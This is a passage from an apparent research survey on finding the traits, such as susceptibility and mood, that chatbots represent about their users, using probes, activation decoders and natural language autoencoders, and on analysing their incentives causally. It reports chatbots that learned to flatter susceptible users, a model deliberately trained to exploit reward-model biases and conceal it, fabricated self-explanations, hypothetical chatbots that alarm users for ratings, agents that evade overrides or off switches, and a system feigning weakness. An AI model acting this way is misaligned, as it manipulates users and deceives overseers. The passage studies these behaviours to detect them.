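Steering Claude towards the emotion directions "loving", "happy" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. The steering may have changed the assistant's tone rather than its estimate of the user's emotion, because activity along the "loving" direction rises just before the model replies, even to users who express no such feeling. To test whether the model flatters users when it detects a certain mood in them, a researcher would have to change only its estimate of the user's emotion, perhaps along the directions for the other speaker, and check whether flattery increased.

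Other work on emotion mostly studies emotion expressed in text. *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* (Maheswaran and Desarkar, 2026) compared emotion directions across several labelled collections, including tweets and everyday dialogues. A direction taken from one collection could identify which of two texts in another expressed the emotion, with little loss of accuracy. This is evidence of a general representation of emotion in text. It can't show whether a chatbot attributes the emotion to its user, because the task was only to identify emotion in a text, with no assistant replying to a user.

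Maheswaran and Desarkar also found that the prompt affects what a probe can detect. When Llama-3.1-8B was given only a tweet, a probe on the last position identified the emotion with an accuracy of at most 0.57. Accuracy rose to 0.81 when the prompt asked the model to identify the emotion, but was only 0.58 with a longer version of the same request. Without a request, the information might be at an earlier position, which this probe didn't cover. Still, a measurement taken after a question about emotion may overstate how much a chatbot registers when someone is just talking to it.

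### The list can repeat the omission

A probe can only sort users into the categories its designer gave it. Chen and colleagues originally included a non-binary gender category, but removed it because of problems with the simulated data and the resulting classifiers, such as confusion between gender identity and sexual orientation. Their final probes place every user on a scale between female and male, so they could not show whether the models represent some users as non-binary.

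Belief Self-Distillation has the same limitation because the researchers choose the questions, even though the model supplies the labels. If a chatbot represented a user as lonely, its answer to the question about emotional state would still have to be "sad", "neutral" or one of the other four options. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of attributes shapes the user vector, which may not capture everything the model represents about a user. Training only pushes the vector's 128 numbers to encode information that helps answer the 13 questions, so an analyst can't count on finding an unlisted variable there.

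In the favourite-colour experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot treated users who like red worse than other users. None of the 13 attributes on the list concerns colour, so an analyst could read all of them correctly and still not know why.

The designer of the chatbot from the first section could add susceptibility to the list and train a probe for it. But someone who thought of doing so could also have put susceptibility in the causal diagram. A fixed list is useful for checking variables the designer already suspects or has deliberately left out. If the same person makes both the diagram and the list, a variable they never thought of will probably be missing from both. This is one reason to try open-ended decoders, which don't start from a list.

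## Can a psychological variable that nobody listed be found inside a model?

A probe scores an attribute that its designer chose, but an open-ended decoder produces text, which could describe a trait that nobody had in mind. Whether it does depends on how researchers train the decoder, what questions they use and how they label its output.

### Decoders that answer questions about activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced one such decoder in *LatentQA* (2024), a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, applied the idea to models' representations of users. They trained decoders for two open Meta chatbots, the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

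The decoder starts as a copy of the chatbot. The researchers run the chatbot on a conversation and record its activations. They then give the decoder a row of placeholder question marks, followed by a real question, such as what the chatbot thinks the user's nationality is. They insert the recorded activations at the placeholders. Training adjusts the decoder until its answers match what the chatbot goes on to do.

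The researchers need the chatbot's revealed beliefs to know which answer is right. Holmov and colleagues got these by asking the chatbot multiple-choice questions about the user, while Choi and colleagues inferred them from ordinary replies. If someone asks where to renew a driver's licence and the chatbot gives directions to an office in Tokyo, it is assuming that the user lives in Japan. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged which value of the attribute the chatbot had assumed in each reply, choosing from a fixed list or answering "none of the above".

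The training data covered 80 attribute categories, each with 3 to 20 values. Each example paired a system message that revealed an attribute's value (the user exercises a few times a month) with a question whose answer should depend on it (how many calories to eat per day). The researchers kept a pair only if the reply revealed the intended value and was more likely to do so than with a blank system message. For the smaller chatbot, they kept about a fifth of nearly 400,000 pairs. The decoder received activations only from the user's question, so it couldn't copy the answer from the system message.

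Choi and colleagues trained decoders on 74 categories and held back six, including gender, age group and marital status. On attributes missing from its training, the smaller chatbot's decoder did about as well as, or better than, asking the chatbot an open question in all but one of their tests.

They also tested the decoder on PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had filled in a survey about themselves. It identified the user's gender correctly 61 per cent of the time, while asking the chatbot directly gave the right answer 56 per cent of the time. It agreed with the chatbot's revealed belief 73 per cent of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' true gender did. The decoder therefore also picks up some of the chatbot's mistaken assumptions.

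The 73 per cent figure covers only gender and only the smaller chatbot, because the follow-up requests can themselves suggest an answer. When the researchers asked Llama for a story about the user, it almost always wrote about a woman. Two requests worked, one for a Wikipedia-style summary box and one for an obituary, and the researchers kept only conversations in which both responses indicated the same gender. They found no usable requests for the other attributes or for the larger chatbot. Measuring revealed beliefs about susceptibility would probably be at least as hard.

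Direct questions worked much worse with the larger chatbot. It named the user's gender correctly 26 per cent of the time when it could answer freely and 6 per cent with multiple-choice options, while the decoder was correct 47 per cent of the time. Guessing between male and female would probably do about as well as the decoder, so these results are mainly evidence that asking is unreliable. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable.

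### Reading an attribute without controlling it

To test whether the chatbot's replies depend on what the decoder reads, the researchers chose a new value, such as Lebanon for a user the chatbot had placed in Switzerland. They adjusted the recorded activations in 20 small steps until the decoder's answers matched the new value. Then they put the altered activations back into the chatbot and checked whether its replies changed.

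A decoder that used only the chatbot's middle layer could read attributes about as well as one that used every layer, but only the all-layer decoder steered the chatbot well. When the researchers steered with the middle-layer decoder, its output switched to the new value, but the chatbot's behaviour changed much less. One likely reason is that the layers below the middle still carried the original information, which the chatbot could use while writing its reply. A developer who tried to erase an estimate of susceptibility with a single-layer decoder might see the estimate disappear from the decoder's output while the chatbot kept flattering the same users.

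As a further check, Choi and colleagues found small sets of neurons that influenced whether the chatbot placed a user in France, India or South Korea. When they amplified these neurons, the chatbot's answers changed, and both decoders' answers changed accordingly, although neither decoder had been trained on such changes. Passing these tests doesn't mean the decoder has found the one true representation of the attribute, and Choi and colleagues don't claim that it does.

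### Answers that pass through a list of concepts

A decoder is a language model, so it can make a plausible guess instead of reading the answer from the other model's internal activity, and an analyst who sees only the answer can't tell which it did. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by making the decoder base every answer on a short list of concepts that people can inspect.

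An *encoder* holds a dictionary of 32,768 directions in the activations of the smaller Llama chatbot. For each token (a word or word fragment), it calculates how strongly each direction is present, keeps the 16 strongest and sets the rest to zero:

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

Here a is the chatbot's activations, W_enc contains the dictionary's directions, b is a learned adjustment, and W_emb turns the surviving concepts back into activations. The decoder receives a′ and a question, but never a. The encoder never receives the question, so the concepts it selects can't depend on the question.

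Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers cut passages of web text into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens. The chatbot reads the first two pieces, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. This stage needs no labels, because the encoder learns whatever concepts help predict the text that follows. In the second stage, the researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder on the earlier Transluce project's questions about users, leaving out gender and age for testing. After enough training on web text, the decoder answered questions about these two attributes roughly as well as one without the bottleneck.

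Huang and colleagues then looked for things the chatbot did not report about itself. They asked Llama for large prime numbers it had not memorised, and included the answer in the message as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a mathematical trick. The decoder often reported the hint, but the version that did best bypassed the list of concepts, and the 16-concept version had some success only after the longest training tested on this task.

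The decoder's output might also have reflected only that the message *contained* a hint, not that Llama had used it. The difference hardly matters in this experiment, because Llama couldn't answer without the hint. It would matter for susceptibility, because a message can show that a user is easily led even if that has no effect on the reply.

The list of concepts helps when the decoder gives a surprising answer. Llama usually explains its refusals of harmful requests by citing the user's safety. But when Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, about half of the decoder's answers referred to legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that included legal or formal contexts. However, the same label also covered full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active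 in many texts unrelated to liability.

The evidence is better for a mistake in arithmetic. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and the decoder's output mentioned times and dates in about 30 per cent of such cases. Date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90 per cent. Earlier work had already shown that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error, so here the decoder had identified something that influences Llama's answer.

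### Asking the model for its picture of the user

A simpler method is to ask the model what it assumes. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) gave models a user's message and told them to "infer your top three possible mental models of User A", with a probability for each. One user asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets. GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.3 to the possibility that this person knew they might be in the wrong and wanted reassurance.

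Most of the messages came from collections used in earlier research on sycophancy, including requests for personal advice and posts by people at fault in a conflict. In the three collections about social situations, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions. It appeared in 12 to 16 per cent of responses on average, and in 28 per cent of GPT-4o's responses to the posts by people at fault. In a collection of general chatbot conversations, the most common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

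Cheng and colleagues then asked the models to score each user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions. They expected higher scores on six of them to go with more sycophancy: wanting emotional support, company, a sense of belonging, or validation; being right; and knowing more about the situation than the model does. They expected higher scores on the other three, wanting information, practical help, or objectivity, to go with less sycophancy.

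They trained linear probes on the activations of two Llama models to connect these scores with the models' internals. Many of the probes were trained on another model's scores, such as Gemini's description of a user whose message Llama had read. Such a probe finds whatever in Llama's activations best predicts Gemini's scores, which may not be an assumption that Llama itself makes. Steering is therefore the more important evidence. When the researchers steered Llama towards the assumptions they had expected to increase sycophancy, it offered users more emotional validation and gave vaguer answers. Steering away from those assumptions had the opposite effect. Steering with these probes reduced the general quality of replies, as rated by a separate model, by at most about 10 per cent, compared with over 50 per cent for probes that Cheng and colleagues had trained directly on sycophancy.

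Contrary to the hypothesis, steering the model towards the assumption that the user wants objectivity made its answers *more* indirect, with more hedging and vaguer suggestions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a less objective reply may be more opinionated and therefore more direct. The result shows that a direction's name may not predict the effect of steering along it. An analyst who had seen only the label "objectivity-seeking" would probably have strengthened that direction to reduce sycophancy and instead increased indirectness, which is one form of it.

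They also applied the method to eight long conversations between chatbots and people who had suffered severe psychological harm from delusions that the chatbots had reinforced. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores for the assumptions linked to sycophancy rose as the conversations went on. Llama's scores for all the assumptions fell, possibly because it handles long texts less well.

Asking a model what it assumes can also change what is being measured. When the researchers had a model state its assumptions before replying, the reply could become more sycophantic. An analyst should therefore ask in a separate copy of the conversation.

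A stated assumption about the user may also be wrong. Cheng and colleagues wrote statements that implicitly asked for validation. When people read these as addressed to another person, they thought the speaker wanted comfort or encouragement 94 per cent of the time. When they imagined saying them to an AI system, they expected such support only 58 per cent of the time. The models scored the wish for validation highly, as if the user were talking to another person.

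### What would have happened to susceptibility?

Suppose the designer of the chatbot in case A had all three methods but had never thought of susceptibility. Transluce's 80 categories would then not have included it. The judge would have had no category for a reply that flattered someone because it assumed they were easily led, so the data would have contained no example of this assumption.

The decoder might have been able to detect an unlisted variable, since it could answer questions about attributes missing from its training. Choi and colleagues also found that a decoder trained on the more general data from *LatentQA* could read user attributes nearly as well on one test and at least as well on others. But their tests always named the attribute and listed its possible values, and a designer who asks the decoder how easily a user is swayed has already thought of susceptibility. One of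 their example questions is more open and asks for the main thing the assistant assumes about the user. The answer could include an unlisted trait, but the researchers used the question to steer the chatbot towards a chosen country, not to look for such traits.

The concept dictionary has an advantage here because it wasn't built from a list of attributes, so it could contain a direction for susceptibility that nobody planned. However, the encoder learns concepts that help predict the next few words of web pages, and these may not include a trait that matters mainly in conversations with a chatbot.

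Even if the dictionary contained such a concept, its label might not make it recognizable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how such directions are usually named. A person or a model looks at the texts where a direction is most active and notes what they have in common. The resulting labels can describe wording instead of meaning. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, Llama assumed the user was a man, and the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A concept that tracked susceptibility might similarly be labelled "mentions of horoscopes", and an analyst searching the labels for gullibility would miss it.

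The analyst could ignore the labels and compare the concepts active when the chatbot flatters users with those active when it is honest. With 32,768 concepts and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, about 33 would appear to differ by chance, so the analyst would have to check the candidates on new conversations. In the favourite-colour experiment by Williams and colleagues, this search would probably find a concept for the colour red. That would expose the targeting, but the analyst would still have to work out what red indicated.

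Of the three methods, asking the model came closest to finding a variable nobody had listed. Cheng and colleagues added "seeking validation" to the nine dimensions because it was prominent in the free descriptions. This was little surprise, since they had suspected from the start that models assume users want reassurance and had chosen messages known to provoke sycophancy. Seeking validation is also closely related to susceptibility but distinct from it, like the wish for confirmation on the list by Holmov and colleagues.

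Counting phrases would also miss a rare trait. In case A, fewer than 3 per cent of users show the cue, so even if the model described all of them as easily flattered, the phrase would be far less common than "seeking validation" was. The analyst would have to know which conversations to look at, such as those in which the reply differed from what most users got.

A model might not report a variable it exploits. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval nearly always justified their harmful advice as good for the user, and Llama made up a story about its prime numbers. Training on users' ratings could make such reports even rarer, because few people would rate a chatbot highly for telling them they were easy to flatter. A model might also fail to report a trait because it can't put the information it carries into words.

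### Descriptions that nobody asked for

Some work published in 2026 dispenses with the question altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a pair of language models at Anthropic. One, the *verbaliser*, receives a single activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The other, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions from which the reconstructor does well:

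share of variation recovered = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. After training, the pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbaliser and reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study and are first trained on text summaries written by Claude, because without this step the verbaliser produces nonsense.

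This method found an assumption about users that nobody had listed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions showed that it had represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. The user had mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian began before that word, and the reply was still in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine a question to a decoder that would have led them to the same observation.

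However, a person's first language isn't a psychological variable. The researchers also knew which conversations to examine, because an answer in Russian is hard to overlook. If a chatbot flattered a few per cent of its users, researchers would have no such sign of which conversations to examine.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether such descriptions contain information that a model can't report. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, blog posts and essays and asked it for the writer's age group or native language. They then asked again, replacing the text with descriptions of Qwen's own activations at a few random points in it. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording of the question, and the same was true when it was asked what period old books were from. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than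 Qwen from the text alone, so a developer may gain less from the method with a more capable model.

### When are the descriptions true?

The descriptions often contain false statements. In Anthropic's tests, claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details such as quotations or names, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but a claim that the model represents a user as gullible can't be checked this way, because the text only shows what the user wrote.

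A description can be false even when the activation can be reconstructed from it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that in simulated tasks with known answers, verbalisers and reconstructors consistently developed private codes, in which false wording helped the reconstructor recover the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Anurin's finding that publicly released autoencoders mostly summarise their input and rely heavily on invented quotations.

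Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in their autoencoders. When they paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This makes a code based on exact wording unlikely, but a code based on meaning could survive these changes. If the two models had learned to use "elderly" where "easily led" would be accurate, the French translation would still mean "elderly" and the reconstructor would still succeed.

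The training objective may also lead the verbaliser to omit a trait. A score of 0.6 to 0.8 means that 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations is missing from the reconstruction, and an estimate of one user's susceptibility could easily be part of what is missing. Bazzani and Mossing found that with longer training, the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about methods for solving mathematics problems, even as reconstruction improved. They suggest that the verbaliser may drop useful information to make room for details that help reconstruction more.

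Researchers can also miss a variable if they don't examine the right tokens. Describing every token of a long conversation is impractical, so when Anthropic's researchers studied whether Claude knew it was being tested, they sampled 50 tokens from each conversation. In one set of conversations, Claude openly said it suspected a test more often than this suspicion appeared in the descriptions, because the samples usually included no tokens from the relevant passage.

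Averaging the activations over many tokens takes less computation, but it works best for information that is present throughout the text. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging made it easier to detect that a model had fabricated a record, which was detectable throughout the fabricated passage, but harder to recover a secret word that was detectable mainly at the start of a reply. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude seems to retrieve emotions from earlier in a conversation when they become relevant, so averaging might dilute the signal of a user's mood.

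Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes preliminary work that averages over a whole message and breaks the result down into learned features, without a preset list of traits. A model acting as judge chose these features over token-by-token ones as a complete description of a message 77 per cent of the time. Nobody has yet reported using them to find an unlisted trait of a user.

### Searching a model that exploits its evaluator

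The closest published equivalent to a search for exploited weaknesses in people is an audit of a model trained to exploit weaknesses in reward models, which score replies during training in place of human raters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had deliberately misaligned. The developers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional research paper, which listed 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this.

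Automated auditors had to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour. Those that could read the autoencoder's descriptions succeeded in some investigations, even without access to the training data. In a typical success, the auditor saw the model add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of that reply and found it labelled as a known reward-model bias. Dictionaries of learned features, similar to the one in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, did not reliably help. They contained features for single biases but none for the general idea.

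This audit was easier in one respect than a search for susceptibility would be. The model had been trained on documents that described the biases, and the autoencoder began as a copy of that model. A chatbot that learned from ratings alone which users to flatter would not have been trained on such documents. The choice of layer also mattered, because autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models.

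A developer who suspects that feedback training has introduced something could also compare the model before and after. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had an autoencoder describe the difference between a model's activations and those of a further-trained version. They could recover the aim of the extra training before the new version produced any text. The method detected harmful changes better than a baseline without access to the activations, but not as well as the best existing techniques. In therapy-talk, this comparison might show a change in how the model treats dependent users, though nobody has tried it.

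Even an accurate description wouldn't establish a response incentive, which depends on how the reply would change if the user were different. Bazzani and Mossing cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several activation-based methods, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The analyst therefore has to make the change and look at the result, as Williams and colleagues did when they described a user as over-dependent.

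Analysts can also change the description. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had learned from its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description of one activation. They used the reconstructor to turn the old and new descriptions into activations, then added the difference between them to the model's own activations at that token. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. If a description called a user "easily led", an analyst could change this to "sceptical" and see whether the flattery stopped. The edits don't always work, though. Attempts to change the planned rhyme in a poem from "rabbit" to "mouse" succeeded about half the time.

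## How can a learned variable be entered in the incentive analysis?

Suppose an analyst finds evidence that the chatbot in case A represents its users' susceptibility. Before adding a node for it to the causal influence diagram and checking the incentives again, the analyst has to decide which causal structure the diagram should show. It could show how users really react, which of those reactions training rewards, or how the trained chatbot represents users' reactions. These structures can differ, so a node may belong in one diagram and not in another.

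### The world, the training process and the agent

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study agents whose actions a supervisor sometimes overrides. Their diagrams show the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimises. They point out that this structure may differ from the one that generates the data.

Evolution strategies compare whole policies by the total reward each one earns, so they favour a policy that earns more by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch. Q-learning estimates the value of each action as if the agent will carry it out and then always take the best available action afterwards. Langlois and Everitt prove that the resulting policy ignores the supervisor's overrides. The supervisor behaves the same way in both cases, but only the diagram for evolution strategies allows for an incentive to avoid the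 overrides. However, an agent that ignores overrides also won't learn to avoid damage that changes its actions.

A chatbot's developer makes a similar choice when deciding how to assign credit for ratings. The first section described a chatbot that worries a calm user with an alarming remark and then earns a high rating by reassuring them. If training credits the remark with approval from the whole conversation, the user's worry lies on a path from the remark to the reward, so the chatbot has an incentive to cause it. Crediting each reply only with its own rating removes this incentive, even though users react the same way, because the later rating is no longer part of the remark's utility.

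The trained chatbot may act on a different structure again. It may have picked up a false idea of its users from human writing, or it may never have learned something that training would have rewarded. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, provide a framework for such cases. It builds on *multi-agent influence diagrams* (MAIDs), in which each agent has its own decision and utility nodes. These diagrams normally assume that all the agents agree on the diagram, and the new framework drops that assumption. An *incomplete information MAID* consists of:

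- a set of agents
- a set of subjective models, each of which contains a diagram with its probabilities and states, for every agent, how likely that agent considers each model in the set
- one model from the set that represents the real situation.

Each model includes beliefs about models that also include beliefs, so the framework can represent what the designer believes about the chatbot's beliefs, and so on. The framework requires agents to know their own beliefs. An agent's expected utility is an average over the models it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities.

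In case A, the agents are the chatbot and the designer, who decides whether to release it. (The release decision doesn't matter here, so the graphs leave it out.) The designer's graph is the one drawn earlier for case A, without susceptibility. The chatbot's graph has the same arrows and two more:

susceptibility → details

susceptibility → rating

The designer is certain of the smaller graph and assumes that the chatbot is too, but the chatbot is certain of the larger one. Foxabbott and colleagues allow a model to treat other people as a fixed part of the environment, so neither graph has to include the user's beliefs about the chatbot. They also note that the model of the real situation can stand for the beliefs of whoever draws it, so the analysis doesn't require a true diagram of a person, which nobody has.

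The framework also covers a chatbot that is unsure which graph is right. Suppose it assigns probability w to the larger graph, and the cue is equally common under both graphs. For a user who shows the cue, flattery has an expected approval of 0.72 on the larger graph and 0.41 on the smaller one, while honesty has 0.48 and 0.79. Averaged over the two graphs, flattery has the higher expected approval when w exceeds about 0.61. A chatbot could therefore represent susceptibility and still be honest with everyone, because it isn't confident enough that the trait matters.

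When agents disagree about the graph, they can behave in ways that neither graph alone would predict. In an example by Foxabbott and colleagues, a person tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly. The person can see the true capabilities and will release only an honest system. The system wrongly believes that the person wants to release only a weak system and can't see its true capabilities. A capable system therefore pretends to be weak, and the person doesn't release it. The system would do best to be honest in the person's graph, and the pretence would succeed in the system's graph.

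The framework gives the analyst somewhere to record the chatbot's graph, but not a way to find out what the graph contains.

### Four tests for a proposed node

No established method exists for finding this out, but an analyst could combine the techniques described so far. The procedure below is a synthesis of this kind, and nobody seems to have carried out all of it on a single model. The analyst proposes a node, perhaps after reading a decoder's output, and asks four questions:

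1. Does evidence in the conversation move the chatbot's representation of the variable?
2. Does moving the representation change the reply?
3. Does the chatbot predict that its reply will change the person's state?
4. Does its choice of reply depend on that prediction?

Susceptibility needs two nodes, one for the user's actual trait and one for the chatbot's *estimate* of it. The estimate is part of the chatbot and lies between the details it reads and the reply it gives:

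susceptibility → details → estimate → reply

The analyst tests whether evidence moves the estimate by editing a conversation and reading the chatbot's activations before and after. In case A, adding the cue to a user's message should raise the estimate from nearly zero to about 0.65, and adding an equally long detail that isn't a cue should make little difference. If so, the analyst can draw the arrow from the details to the estimate. If no realistic edit has an effect, the analyst has probably misnamed the representation and should propose a different node. A positive result doesn't yet change the incentives, because the chatbot may carry an estimate it never uses.

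The analyst then keeps the text fixed and steers the estimate. If the reply switches from honesty to flattery, and steering equally far in random directions does not cause this switch, the estimate influences the reply. The mediation analysis by Chen and colleagues combined these two steps for demographic attributes. The analyst can then add susceptibility to the chatbot's graph, with arrows to the details and the rating, and the graph admits a response incentive.

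Whether the incentive exists depends on approval rates, so the analyst also has to measure how users with high and low estimates rate honest and flattering replies. The rates in case A make flattery worthwhile above an estimate of 0.4. The analyst could steer the estimate in small steps to find the level at which the chatbot switches to flattery. If it switched at 0.1, it would either be overestimating how much users like flattery or be flattering them for reasons unrelated to approval.

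If steering doesn't change the reply, the chatbot isn't using the estimate. The response incentive still belongs in the diagram of the training process, because further training could teach the chatbot to do so.

Next, the analyst checks what the chatbot predicts about the effects of its own replies. The analyst can ask a separate copy how the user will feel after each of two openings, or use the betting procedure by Richens and colleagues. For susceptibility, the prediction should be the same for every reply within one conversation. If it is, there is no instrumental control incentive on susceptibility, and the analyst can stop. If the chatbot predicts a change over months, later susceptibility needs its own node.

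Mood needs separate nodes from the start, one for the mood in which the user arrives and one for the mood after the opening. Leaving out the message that reveals the earlier mood, the chatbot's graph for case B is:

mood before → opening

mood before → mood after

opening → mood after → rating

If the chatbot predicts distress with probability 0.7 after an alarming opening and 0.2 after a plain one, its graph contains an arrow from the opening to the later mood. If the graph also has an arrow from the later mood to the rating, it admits an instrumental control incentive on that mood. But a chatbot that tries to avoid upsetting people needs the same prediction, so the prediction alone doesn't show what the chatbot uses it for.

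### Responding to distress and trying to cause it

The hardest thing to test is whether the chatbot's choice depends on the predicted effect, and steering can easily mislead the analyst here. Steering the chatbot's belief about a user tests whether it responds to the variable, not whether it tries to change the person. If the analyst steers the estimate of the user's present mood towards distress and the chatbot starts to comfort the user, this shows only that the chatbot responds to distress, because a chatbot that had never upset anyone would do the same.

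Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a more suitable test. By their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good for it. Someone who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money may know that the fire will destroy a neighbour's car. He would call off the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but not if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

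Let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative, U the utility and Y the variable in question. The central condition is:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y as π would have left it]

In case B, expected approval is 0.84 for the alarming opening and 0.74 for the plain one. If the plain opening left as many users distressed as the alarming one does, its expected approval would also be 0.84, making it just as good. So a chatbot that uses the alarming opening, and whose own graph has these numbers, intends to distress users.

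Ward and colleagues also require the analyst to fix the outcome in no more circumstances than necessary. Suppose the alarming opening distresses everyone the plain one would, and others. Then 20 per cent of users are distressed either way and 50 per cent only after the alarming opening. Guaranteeing distress in that 50 per cent is enough to raise the plain opening to 0.84, so the chatbot intends distress only in those users. If the alarming wording itself earned the extra approval and mood made no difference, guaranteeing distress would leave the plain opening at 0.74, and distress would be a side effect.

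Because an agent's subjective graph is difficult to examine, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if its policy changes when someone fixes that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that chooses optimally under every intervention and keeps its usual policy only when it gains by doing so. The second condition matters in case B because both openings earn the same approval once distress is certain, so an optimal chatbot could keep using the alarming one. The analyst can break the tie by giving alarming wording a penalty smaller than the ten percentage points it normally gains.

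The results would then look like this for a user who arrives calm:

| What the analyst does | Chatbot that only responds to distress | Chatbot that tries to cause distress |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Opens plainly | Opens with alarm |
| Steers the estimate of the present mood to "distressed" | Comforts the user | Comforts the user |
| Guarantees distress after either opening | Opens plainly | Switches to the plain opening |

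Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to OpenAI's GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the message added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to make the user seek help. In another example, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user had said the word, but carried on when the user said "apple".

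The test can also give a wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, the model refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the added sentence named the explosive. Alternatively, the sentence may have changed how GPT-4 weighed helpfulness against harmlessness.

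Mood could cause a similar problem. If the analyst tells a chatbot that its user will be distressed whatever it does, the chatbot may become gentler because of its safety training, and the analyst could mistake this for evidence of manipulation. As a control, the analyst can instead tell the chatbot that the user will stay calm after either opening. This also removes the gain from causing distress, but gives the chatbot no reason to take extra care.

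The variable an agent intends to influence must lie on a directed path from its decision to its utility, which is also the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive. But an incentive concerns what optimal policies would gain, while an intention concerns the agent's actual policy. Ward and colleagues illustrate the difference with CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the trained agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. Although training had rewarded the agent for getting the coin, getting it did not fully explain the agent's behavior. Similarly, a chatbot might use alarming openings for a reason other than the approval that distress brings.

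The behavioural test assumes that the analyst and the agent share a causal graph. If the chatbot represented something broader than distress, such as how closely the user is paying attention, guaranteeing distress might not guarantee what the chatbot was aiming at. Analysts are less likely to choose the wrong variable if they first check that evidence changes the proposed variable and that steering it changes the reply.

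### How many indicators does a hidden trait need?

Several accounts of a hidden trait can fit the same data, even if the data are unlimited. Statisticians then say the model's parameters are not *identifiable*. Counting the unknowns shows how this can happen.

Suppose a trait has two values, susceptible or not, and there are two yes/no indicators: whether a user shows the cue and whether they approve of an honest reply. Suppose also that the indicators are independent among users with the same value of the trait. The five unknowns are the share of susceptible users and the frequency of each indicator in each group. The data provide only three independent numbers, because the frequencies of the four possible combinations add up to one. Many sets of values therefore fit the data. The first column below shows case A under an honest chatbot, and the second shows different values that fit the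 same data.

| | Small group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who are susceptible | 2% | 10% |
| Susceptible users who show the cue | 90% | 27.8% |
| Other users who show the cue | 1% | 0% |
| Susceptible users who approve of honesty | 30% | 47.6% |
| Other users who approve of honesty | 80% | 82.5% |

In both accounts, 2.78 per cent of users show the cue, 79 per cent approve, and 1.32 per cent do both. But in the second account, five times as many users are susceptible, and they have a milder form of the trait.

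A third yes/no indicator, such as whether the user asks for reassurance, makes seven unknowns and seven observable numbers. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, prove that three such indicators are generically enough for a two-valued trait. In this simple case, some algebra gives the share s of susceptible users:

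(1 − 2s)² / (s(1 − s)) = T² / (C₁₂ × C₁₃ × C₂₃)

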